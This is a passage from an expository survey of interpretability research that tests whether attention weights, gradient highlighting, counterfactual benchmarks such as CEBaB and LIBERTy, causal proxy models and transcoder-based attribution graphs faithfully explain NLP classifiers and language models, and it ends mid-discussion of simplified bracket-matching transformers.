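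The final step is linear, so we can convert each word's representation into a score before averaging without changing the result. An example therefore needs only one score per word. The table shows two imaginary networks that give the same attention weights to "Not a great movie". One network's encoder processes each word separately, while the other's mixes information between words. Negative scores count towards a negative label.

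| Word | Attention weight | Score, words kept separate | Score, words mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.60 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| a | 0.05 | 0 | −1.3 |
| great | 0.30 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| movie | 0.05 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Weighted average | | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Both networks give the review a 0.23 probability of being positive, and their heat maps are identical, with "not" shaded darkest. Moving all the attention weight to "movie" would raise the probability to 0.50 in the network that keeps words separate, but only to 0.25 in the one that mixes them. In the mixing network, the encoder has already spread the negative sentiment to every position, so it hardly matters which positions get the most weight.

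Most of the disputed classifiers used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions and updates a running summary at each word, so the representation of a word such as "movie" can depend on the whole review.

### Attention compared with other measures

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM classifiers on film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital records, and also tested question answering and language inference. For sentiment, they used single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), averaging 19 words, and IMDB film reviews, averaging 179. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

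The comparison used a gradient method and leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and measures how much the output changes. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 if they match completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDB, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. The figures for SST were only slightly higher. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

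With an encoder that processed each word separately, agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDB and 0.69 on SST. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. With the weights fixed, a word in such a model can affect the output only through its own representation, which the model multiplies by that word's weight.

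Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives the true importance of each word. Most words in a review are filler, and random differences in how two methods rank words like "the" and "of" would lower τ. Jain and Wallace reply that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, even though filler affected that comparison too. They concede that the methods might still agree on the few most important words, which are the ones that matter to a reader of a heat map. The weights are therefore a poor guide to how much each word affects the output across a whole review, but this comparison alone doesn't show that a heat map highlights the wrong words.

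### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the word representations fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and can't exceed 0.69.

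An IMDB review called a film a waste of time. The classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with most of the attention weight on "waste". A search for alternative weights found a set that favoured "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the label, so a heat map that singles out either is misleading.

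In most datasets, the search found nearly opposite weights for many texts. The main exception was hospital records the model had classified as belonging to diabetic patients. A few words probably decide those cases, and moving the weight away from them changed the output.

This is good evidence against the claim that a review got a negative label because the model put its attention weight on "waste", since the label would have been the same with the weight elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the word "waste" caused the negative label, because the encoder may have carried the effect of "waste" into the representation of "was", as in the mixing network in the table.

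### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They ignored the encoder and asked only whether the weights show which representations matter to the rest of the model. To remove a representation, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others to sum to 1. They tested classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted ratings from reviews on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp.

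Some of these classifiers computed attention over whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. On IMDB, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the predicted rating of 14.4% of reviews, compared with 3.6% for a randomly chosen sentence. Serrano and Smith found the same pattern on the other datasets, so attention carries some information about importance. But in 86% to 91% of texts, the model gave the same label without the most heavily weighted sentence, possibly because other sentences expressed the same opinion.

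Serrano and Smith removed representations one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the label changed, then repeated the process in other orders. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than a random order. However, an order based on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's confidence in its label, often needed fewer still. For every model with an encoder that mixed words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. This result holds even if gradients aren't the true measure of importance, because if removing five words can change the label, a ranking that needs fifty removals has not put the decisive words at the top.

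The comparison favours gradients in one respect, because attention weights are never negative and so cannot distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. In the network that keeps words separate, "great" has a weight of 0.30, but removing it would make the negative label more certain. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might identify influential words, whichever label those words favour.

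The encoder made a large difference. Models that computed attention over single words from a recurrent encoder often kept their label until most of the words had been removed, which suggests that the encoder had spread the evidence widely. Models with no encoder changed their labels much sooner, and their attention weights ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Leaving out the encoder could therefore help attention weights refer to actual words, but accuracy on the three review datasets was about four to six percentage points lower than with a recurrent encoder.

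### Whether the weights can be changed on their own

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but object to their search for alternative weights. A trained classifier computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from those parameters and chose new ones separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained model would produce such weights. The search was also easy, because a typical IMDB review has 179 weights but only one output to preserve. Finally, finding another possible explanation does not prove the original false, because attention could provide one explanation among several.

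Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. The F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. If a model barely benefits from its attention weights, shuffling them is bound to change little, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news datasets on which attention made almost no difference. They kept SST as a borderline case, although attention improved its score by only 0.009, compared with 0.008 on one of the datasets they dropped. For sentiment, their objection weakens Jain and Wallace's experiment, but it also gives people less reason to consult the weights.

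They next retrained the same model from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between runs, so finding very different weights for those patients is less remarkable.

The most important test answered their own objection. They trained a new BiLSTM to imitate the original's outputs with attention weights as different as possible, by minimising

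TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

TVD is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. A single set of parameters now had to work for every review. On IMDB, with λ at 0.001, the new model had an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902. Its probabilities differed from the original's by an average of 0.022, while their attention weights diverged by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. A model trained only to match the outputs, with no reward for different weights, already differed by 0.011 in probability. On SST, the attention weights could differ greatly with almost no effect on the predictions.

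Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that the earlier search exaggerated how easily the weights can change, and their curves support this. But their result is also a stronger version of Jain and Wallace's, because trained classifiers can make nearly the same predictions as the original with very different heat maps.

A last experiment tested whether the original weights contain anything useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and varied the weights it used to average them. On IMDB it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights from the BiLSTM trained to produce different weights. The order was the same on SST. Ordinary training therefore seems to put weight on words that express sentiment.

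However, the score measures agreement with the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using in tests of faithfulness. It shows that the weights help another model do the task, not that the BiLSTM's own labels depended on the words it weighted most. The BiLSTM trained to produce different weights illustrates the difference, because it classified reviews as well as the original did even though its weights lowered the simple network's score.

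### What each side assumes

Jacovi and Goldberg link each experiment to one of three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness: Jain and Wallace's search to the prediction assumption, Wiegreffe and Pinter's retraining to the model assumption, and Serrano and Smith's removals to the linearity assumption. Each experiment is open to an objection about its assumption. Jain and Wallace found several explanations for one prediction, but the trained model would have produced only one of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's two classifiers make nearly the same predictions, but they might work differently, in which case each heat map could accurately explain its own classifier. Serrano and Smith's removals are hard to interpret when any one of several sentences is enough to produce the label.

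The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several valid explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their own results should caution anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation." They mainly defend attention as a plausible explanation and a partial view of the model's workings. That seems fair, since the weights show exactly how the model averaged its representations, but it is a mistake to treat them as a description of the words themselves.

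*Order in the Court* (2021) lists other researchers' attempts to repair attention, such as by training it to favour fewer words or accounting for the size of the representation that each weight multiplies. It also mentions the more basic question, raised in a 2020 paper, of why anyone should worry whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

### Attention in language models

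The classifiers of 2019 usually had one or two layers of attention, so it was obvious which weights to display. A transformer has attention in every layer, split into parallel units called heads. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 sets of weights, and anyone who wants a single heat map has to choose how to combine them.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights of four generative models in every layer and head. They added a bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax step, which increased attention to these by 16% to 24%. This had no measurable effect on two models, seemed to harm one, and had mixed effects on the other that roughly cancelled out, whereas a consistent effect would be expected if attention controlled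 how the models used earlier text. The evidence is thin because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for words five positions back, but the null results concerned words 40 to 90 positions back. Comparisons of attention weights between models can also mislead. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), agreement between language models' attention weights hardly changed when the analysis moved from sentences to single words, but agreement about which parts affected the answer fell sharply.

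The broadest recent test treats attention as one highlighting method among others. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attention and gradient explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For attention, they averaged the weights over all layers and heads. Each explanation picks out the top 20% of a text's tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the test measures how much of the prediction survives when only those remain:

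retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

Here s is the model's score for its prediction. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive. It gives a text with only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than random should have a win rate of about 50%, or slightly less on very short texts, because ties count as losses.

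Because the random sets leave equally fragmented text, a model's odd reaction to fragments should affect both sides of the comparison. This makes a high win rate more informative than a raw sufficiency score. As a further check, Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unpicked tokens with passages from other texts instead of deleting them. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, on SST-2 (the two-label version of the SST sentences) and IMDB.

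| Model | SST-2: attention, deletion | SST-2: attention, replacement | SST-2: gradient, deletion | IMDB: attention, deletion | IMDB: attention, replacement | IMDB: gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 91.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 75.3 | 47.4 |
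| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 56.1 | 47.4 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 53.9 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

On short sentences, attention was modestly better than random words, and its win rate with replacement never reached 60%. On long reviews, it did very well for some models and no better than chance for others. The GPT-2 results are probably weak evidence about sentiment, because in a separate test of prompts the model labelled only 52% of SST-2 sentences correctly with the standard wording, and attention's win rate ranged from 43% to 73% across five wordings.

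With deletion, attention beat gradients in 13 of these 14 comparisons. Jain and Wallace had treated attention's disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention. The deletion result doesn't overturn theirs, because the models and the exact gradient methods differ, but it shows why neither method should be the standard for judging the other.

Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50%. With deletion, 18 of the 56 English settings were anti-faithful, and 14 of those used gradients. Each setting pairs one of the seven models with one of two methods and one of four datasets (the other two datasets cover language inference and news topics). For one film-review phrase containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method ranked "a" as most important for Llama 3.1 and lost to every random set. Several of the 18 were very close to 50%, and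 only nine were below 45%. Since the published margins of error for other settings reach 5.5 points either way, about half of the 18 could be no worse than random.

The choice between deletion and replacement can also reverse the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on language inference, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap as uncertainty. This is sensible, but it leaves an analyst without an answer in a case like this one.

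Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that look right to people do better on their test. Human annotators had marked the important words in the language-inference examples. For three of the models and both methods, the correlation between an explanation's overlap with those marks and its win rate stayed within 0.04 of zero. With 351 to 493 examples in each comparison, they could have missed a true correlation of about 0.1, but not a strong one. The result comes from language inference, where the two ways of removing words disagreed most, and they did not repeat the check for sentiment. Even so, it gives people little reason to trust a heat map just because it shades the words they would have chosen.

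## Restaurant reviews edited to test explanations

Readers of a heat map have to guess what its shading means about the model. Claims about whole topics are easier to test. Suppose a classifier predicts three stars for a restaurant review, and the proposed explanation is that poor service lowered the rating. If so, the classifier should predict a higher rating when someone rewrites only the remark about service. The rewritten review is a counterfactual, a version of the text with one thing changed. It consists of ordinary sentences, unlike the fragments in word-deletion tests.

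Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, turned this idea into a benchmark, a shared test on which researchers can compare explanation methods.

### How workers edited and rated the reviews

Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers 25 cents per edit to change what a review conveyed about food, service, ambiance or noise. A worker might have to make the service sound good, make it sound bad, or remove any sign of what it was like. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The collection contains 15,089 texts, including the originals.

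Five workers then judged whether each text was positive, negative or unclear about each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority judgement of the edited aspect matched the goal.

These ratings show how much each aspect matters to people. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the same change to service raised it by 0.98. For a version of BERT trained to predict the ratings, the figures were 1.90 and 1.42, so BERT seems to give service more weight than people do. A faithful explanation of BERT should reflect the 1.42, even though 0.98 better describes how service affects diners' ratings.

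### Scoring an explanation on one pair

Suppose people give three stars to the review "The pasta was excellent, but the waiter ignored us" and four stars to an edited version, "The pasta was excellent, and the waiter was attentive". The classifier gives a probability for each number of stars, and an explanation method predicts how the edit will change those probabilities.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
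|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, original | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Classifier, edit | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Actual effect | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.35 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Predicted effect | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The actual effect is the classifier's output for the edit minus its output for the original:

effect = N(edit) − N(original)

The method's error is the distance between the actual and predicted effects, averaged over all pairs. Abraham and colleagues measure distance in three ways. L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, here 0.27. Cosine distance compares only direction, from 0 for effects in the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. It is 0.02 here because the method predicted the right kind of change. The norm difference compares only the effects' sizes, and is 0.26 here because the predicted effect is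 about half as large as the actual one. No single measure is enough. For example, a method that predicted the exact opposite of the actual effect would have a perfect norm difference of zero.

### How the methods ranked

The methods had to predict each effect without seeing the edited review. The table gives their errors for BERT, where lower is better.

| Method | How it predicts the effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
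|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | Fits a logistic regression from the four aspect labels to BERT's outputs, then changes one label | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Removes information about the aspect from BERT's internal numbers | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Matched review | Runs BERT on another real review that has the desired aspect labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | Compares BERT's average outputs for reviews with the old and new labels | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
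| TCAV | Measures BERT's sensitivity to an internal direction that represents the aspect | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | Retrains BERT's internal representation to lose the aspect | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Random guess | Subtracts one random set of probabilities from another | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the output among the aspects | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

Abraham and colleagues included the matched review only as a simple baseline, but no method beat it on all three measures. ConceptSHAP did worse than random guessing on two of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM, which did not receive the direction of the change and so could not distinguish better service from worse. CONEXP received the direction but, like the COMPAS regression, cannot separate the effects of features that tend to occur together.

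### A surrogate trained on counterfactuals

S-Learner is a surrogate fitted only to the black box's ordinary outputs. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained surrogates on its counterfactual outputs as well. Their Causal Proxy Model starts as an exact copy of the black box. Training then minimises a weighted sum of losses, of which the two main ones are

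CE(N(x), P(x)) + 3 · CE(N(x̃), P*(x))

N is the black box, which stays fixed, P is the proxy, and P* is the proxy with some of its internal numbers replaced. CE, or cross-entropy, is smallest when two sets of probabilities match. The first term therefore trains P to reproduce the black box's output for the original review, x. The second trains P* to reproduce the black box's output for the edited review, x̃, although P* receives only the original review.

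In the pasta example, the replacement works as follows:

1. The proxy processes the original review, with the waiter who ignored the guests. In a proxy for BERT, 192 of the numbers in the tenth layer are set aside for service.
2. The proxy also processes an unrelated review that praises the service, such as "Friendly staff, but the soup was cold".
3. The program copies the 192 service numbers from the soup review into the pasta review's computation, and the proxy finishes from there.
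4. Training adjusts the proxy so that the result moves closer to the black box's output for the edited pasta review.

Only the copied numbers indicate to the proxy that the service has improved, so training pushes information about service into them. A further loss term trains a small network to read each aspect's label from that aspect's numbers. After training, the method can explain the black box's output for a review without an edited version of the review. The program copies in the service numbers from any training review with the desired label, then subtracts the black box's output for the original review from the proxy's new output. Wu and colleagues also built a simpler version, which adds a special token to the review to signal the change.

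For BERT, the version with replaced numbers had an L2 error of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Wu and colleagues also gave S-Learner the human edits, but it hardly improved, so the gain probably came from training on counterfactual behaviour rather than from the extra data. When they replaced the human edits with real reviews that had the right labels, the token version's L2 error rose from 0.45 to 0.63. For an older recurrent network, the proxy with replaced numbers did worse than asking GPT-3 to write the edited review, with an L2 error of 0.54 compared with 0.49.

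The cosine errors make the proxy look better than it is. Its error for BERT was 0.36, against 0.59 for the best earlier method, but Wu and colleagues also report that running BERT on a randomly chosen training review gave 0.53. A random review can do this well because the actual and predicted effects are both calculated by subtracting BERT's output for the original review. If BERT is confident that the original deserves one star, almost any other review will appear to move the prediction in the right direction. The proxy still improves on 0.53, but by much less than it improves on random guessing, which has an error of 1.00.

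### Matching behaviour without matching the steps

Reproducing counterfactual outputs is a harder test than reproducing ordinary ones. The surrogate that relied on "broken" instead of "refund" would have failed it. A surrogate that passes both tests matches more of the black box's behaviour, but it could still reach the same outputs by different steps, as the two sorting programs do.

There is some direct evidence that the Causal Proxy Model differs from the black box it explains. Wu and colleagues took a review that complained of loud music and tasteless decorations but praised the waiters and the pasta. Both the black box and the proxy predicted a neutral rating. They measured how much each word contributed to a positive rating through the numbers set aside for each aspect, such as noise or service. In the proxy, the contributions totaled −0.98 through the noise numbers, where "loud" was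 the most negative word, and +1.16 through the service numbers. In the same places in the black box, the totals were +0.04 and +0.26, and the highlighted words had no clear connection to noise or service.

Wu and colleagues present this tidy arrangement as an advantage of the proxy, and it does help anybody who wants to understand the proxy. But it describes the black box poorly, because training created the arrangement in the proxy and the black box had no such arrangement in those places. The black box may represent service somewhere else, and a single review is weak evidence. Still, the proxy began with exactly the black box's internal steps, and the training that made it useful as an explanation also moved it away from them. The proxy also remains as large and unreadable as the original. It can estimate how much the rating would rise if the service were better, but nobody can follow how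 it arrives at the estimate.

Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the black box with the proxy, so that the explanations describe the model that makes the decisions. BERT's proxy performs almost as well as BERT, with a macro-F1 of 0.69 compared with 0.70. The proxy's explanations are also more accurate, though still imperfect, when they are explanations of the proxy itself. For the recurrent network, their L2 error was 0.42 for the proxy and 0.54 for the black box.

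### Writing or finding the edited review

An analyst can avoid using a surrogate by having a language model write the edited review and running the black box on it. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, prompted ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and keep the others fixed. Because this method experiments on the black box directly, it works for any model that an analyst can query.

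Since generating text is slow and takes a lot of computing power, they also developed a method that searches for a similar real review, which can be up to 1,000 times faster. They trained an encoder, a network that turns each review into a list of numbers, to place a review closest to versions in which only the intended aspect had changed. Real reviews that share its other aspect labels come next, followed by versions in which the wrong aspect changed, and then unrelated reviews. To explain a rating, the method finds the nearest review with the desired service label and runs the black box on it.

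Gat and colleagues also propose a formal condition called order-faithfulness. Let S(C) be the effect that a method reports for a change C, such as service going from negative to positive, and let CaCE(C) be the true average effect of that change on the black box's output. The method is order-faithful if, for any two changes,

E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] if and only if CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

where E is the average over possible datasets. The reported effects can be too large or too small, so long as they put the changes in the right order. Gat and colleagues regard this as necessary for faithfulness but don't argue that it is sufficient, and it could not be, since it concerns only outputs.

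They prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. However, most of this conclusion follows from their definition of an approximate counterfactual, which requires its errors to average to zero. Suppose better food truly raises the predicted rating by 1.2 stars and better service by 1.0. If a language model always writes about good service too enthusiastically, and this adds 0.4 stars, the method will give service an effect of 1.4 stars and rank it above food. Generating more reviews would not help, since they would all share the same bias.

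The theorem's other half concerns methods that use only observed reviews, their labels for the aspect in question and the black box's outputs. For any such method, Gat and colleagues show how to construct a hidden common cause and a model for which the method gets the order wrong. This proves that these methods can fail, but not that they usually do.

The experiments used CEBaB and five models, including two versions of Llama 2. The table shows the three distances averaged over all five, using either one counterfactual per explanation or the mean of ten.

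| Source of the counterfactual | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small language model trained on CEBaB's human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Nearest review according to the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review with the desired labels on all aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired label on one aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

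Generated reviews clearly did best. Searching more carefully for a real review helped less than might be expected, since the average of ten random reviews was almost as good as the encoder's single best match. The main limit seems to be the collection of reviews to choose from, because the encoder's error with one match fell to 0.09 when Gat and colleagues added the human edits to that collection.

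### Edits that change more than one aspect

All these scores treat the human edit as the right answer. Abraham and colleagues print eight randomly chosen pairs, and at least two show why that is risky. In one pair, workers' versions of the same review read "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The majority label for ambiance is negative for the first and unclear for the second, so the benchmark counts the change between them as removing a negative opinion about ambiance. The rating went from one star to five, although this kind of change raised ratings by 0.91 stars on average. In the other pair, a worker who had to add a complaint about noise changed "this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "this is an extremely loud restaurant". The rating fell from three stars to one, but the edit had also removed the remark about the hotel.

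The difference between the black box's outputs for such a pair is the true effect of the whole edit, not of ambiance or noise alone. A method that correctly predicted a small effect for ambiance would score badly on the Shorebreak pair, while one that had learned how crowdworkers tend to edit could score well. T5 and the best Causal Proxy Models were trained on edits from the same group of workers. Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage of human edits to their quality, but part of it could come from learning the workers' habits.

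Abraham and colleagues checked how much the choice of edit matters by comparing 176 pairs of edits made to the same original review with the same goal. In most pairs, the final ratings differed by at most one star, which the researchers consider minor. But changing the service from negative to positive also changes the rating by only about one star on average. This variation matters less for averages over thousands of pairs than for judging an explanation of one review.

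### Counterfactuals from a known process

More recent work has extended the approach beyond restaurant reviews. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses counterfactual questions to check language models' explanations of their own answers. In *LIBERTy* (2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues replaced the human editors with a process they control completely. They wrote equations for how characteristics such as gender, education and work experience affect one another, with some random variation. GPT-4o then turned each set of values into a text of about 300 words, following a template and a description of the author. To make a counterfactual, the researchers changed one value, recalculated everything that depends on it with the same random variation, and had GPT-4o write the text again from the same template and description. They built three datasets this way: personal statements by job applicants, patients'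 accounts of their symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work.

The results reversed those of Gat and colleagues. Matching each text to a similar one, using an encoder trained on the prediction task, gave an average error of 0.34 and put 74% of the effects it compared in the right order. Counterfactuals generated by a language model had an error of 0.55 and got the order right 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Matching had a smaller lead for GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, with an error of 0.48 compared with 0.58 for generated counterfactuals.

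Toker and colleagues argue that the reversal occurs because tests on human edits measure how well a method imitates human editing, which language models do well on short, simple texts. This argument goes too far, because the black box's responses to human edits are real effects of those edits. But the reversal shows that a method's rank can depend on who or what produced the counterfactuals. LIBERTy may also favour matching, since GPT-4o wrote the texts available for matching in the same way as the correct answers.

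The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In CEBaB, workers change the remark about service and nothing else. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and experience, because the equations link them. Gat and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder in a patient's message, noting that a cough could affect a sore throat. One of the two versions they print also made the sore throat milder, and the other left it mostly unchanged. In a restaurant, an attentive waiter might also have brought the pasta while it was hot. An explanation that poor service lowered the rating by a star could therefore be right about the effect of changing only the remark but wrong about the effect of changing the service itself, or the reverse, so anyone giving that explanation has to specify which effect they mean.

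## Simpler replacements for the parts of a transformer

The Causal Proxy Model starts as an exact copy of a classifier, but training then changes its internal steps. Researchers often build surrogates even when they have a language model's parameters and could study its original steps directly. They usually replace one kind of component and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so they can compare the surrogate with the original layer by layer as well as by its final output.

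### Why full access is not enough

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which then processes each position separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is high enough. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts rather than to a single one, such as a complaint about service. A researcher can therefore learn very little from seeing that a neuron is active. One proposed reason for the mixture is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

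In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an old image model with design problems that later models don't share, and Cammarata reports that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If so, researchers could study networks directly and would have much less need for surrogates. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and most work on surrogates assumes the opposite.

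### From a transcoder to a replacement model

A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input while activating only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. It has far more features than the MLP has neurons, so each feature can specialise. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the input at layer ℓ, the features and the reconstructed MLP output are

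a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over the layers k up to and including ℓ

The encoder W_enc determines what activates each feature, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The decoder W_dec determines what each active feature adds to the output. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

The first sum is the error in reproducing the MLP outputs y^ℓ. The second penalizes every active feature, which keeps the number of active features small. The formula does not refer to how the MLPs compute their outputs.

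The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active for each token. Ameisen and colleagues then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's reconstructions for the original model's MLP outputs. Its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on a test limited to tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Matching the original is harder on such tokens, and an error in one layer of the replacement model also changes the input to the next.

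To explain the output for one prompt, researchers build a local replacement model, which adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct on that prompt and holds the attention weights fixed. Its outputs are identical to the original model's because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the added error terms absorb everything the transcoder missed. The outputs would match even if the transcoder were terrible, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness.

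The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG", the graph had three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features that promote that word's first letter, and these promoted "DAG".

Ameisen and colleagues say that such a graph describes the local replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the two models' responses to internal changes match. In one test, they switched off features in the original model and measured how much later features changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. In another test, they made the same internal change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in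 similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

Fixing the attention weights also leaves some steps unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features that mark B as the correct option, but it could not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step went through attention.

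### Brackets nested deeper than before

Other studies simplify attention, and one gives unusually clear evidence of what simplification can hide. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the type of the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket that is still open.

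The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. Friedman and colleagues found that the first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, roughly by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. The second layer used the depth to find the bracket that needed closing. It did this through attention, which computes two lists of numbers for each position, a query and a key. The query represents the information needed at the current position, and the keys represent the information available at earlier positions. The better an earlier position's key matches the query, the more attention weight that position gets.

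Each query and key in these models had 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues collected them for 1,000 training sequences, found the directions in which they varied most, and discarded the rest. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data, even when the types of bracket were new. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The two also diverged on sequences nested more than 10 deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

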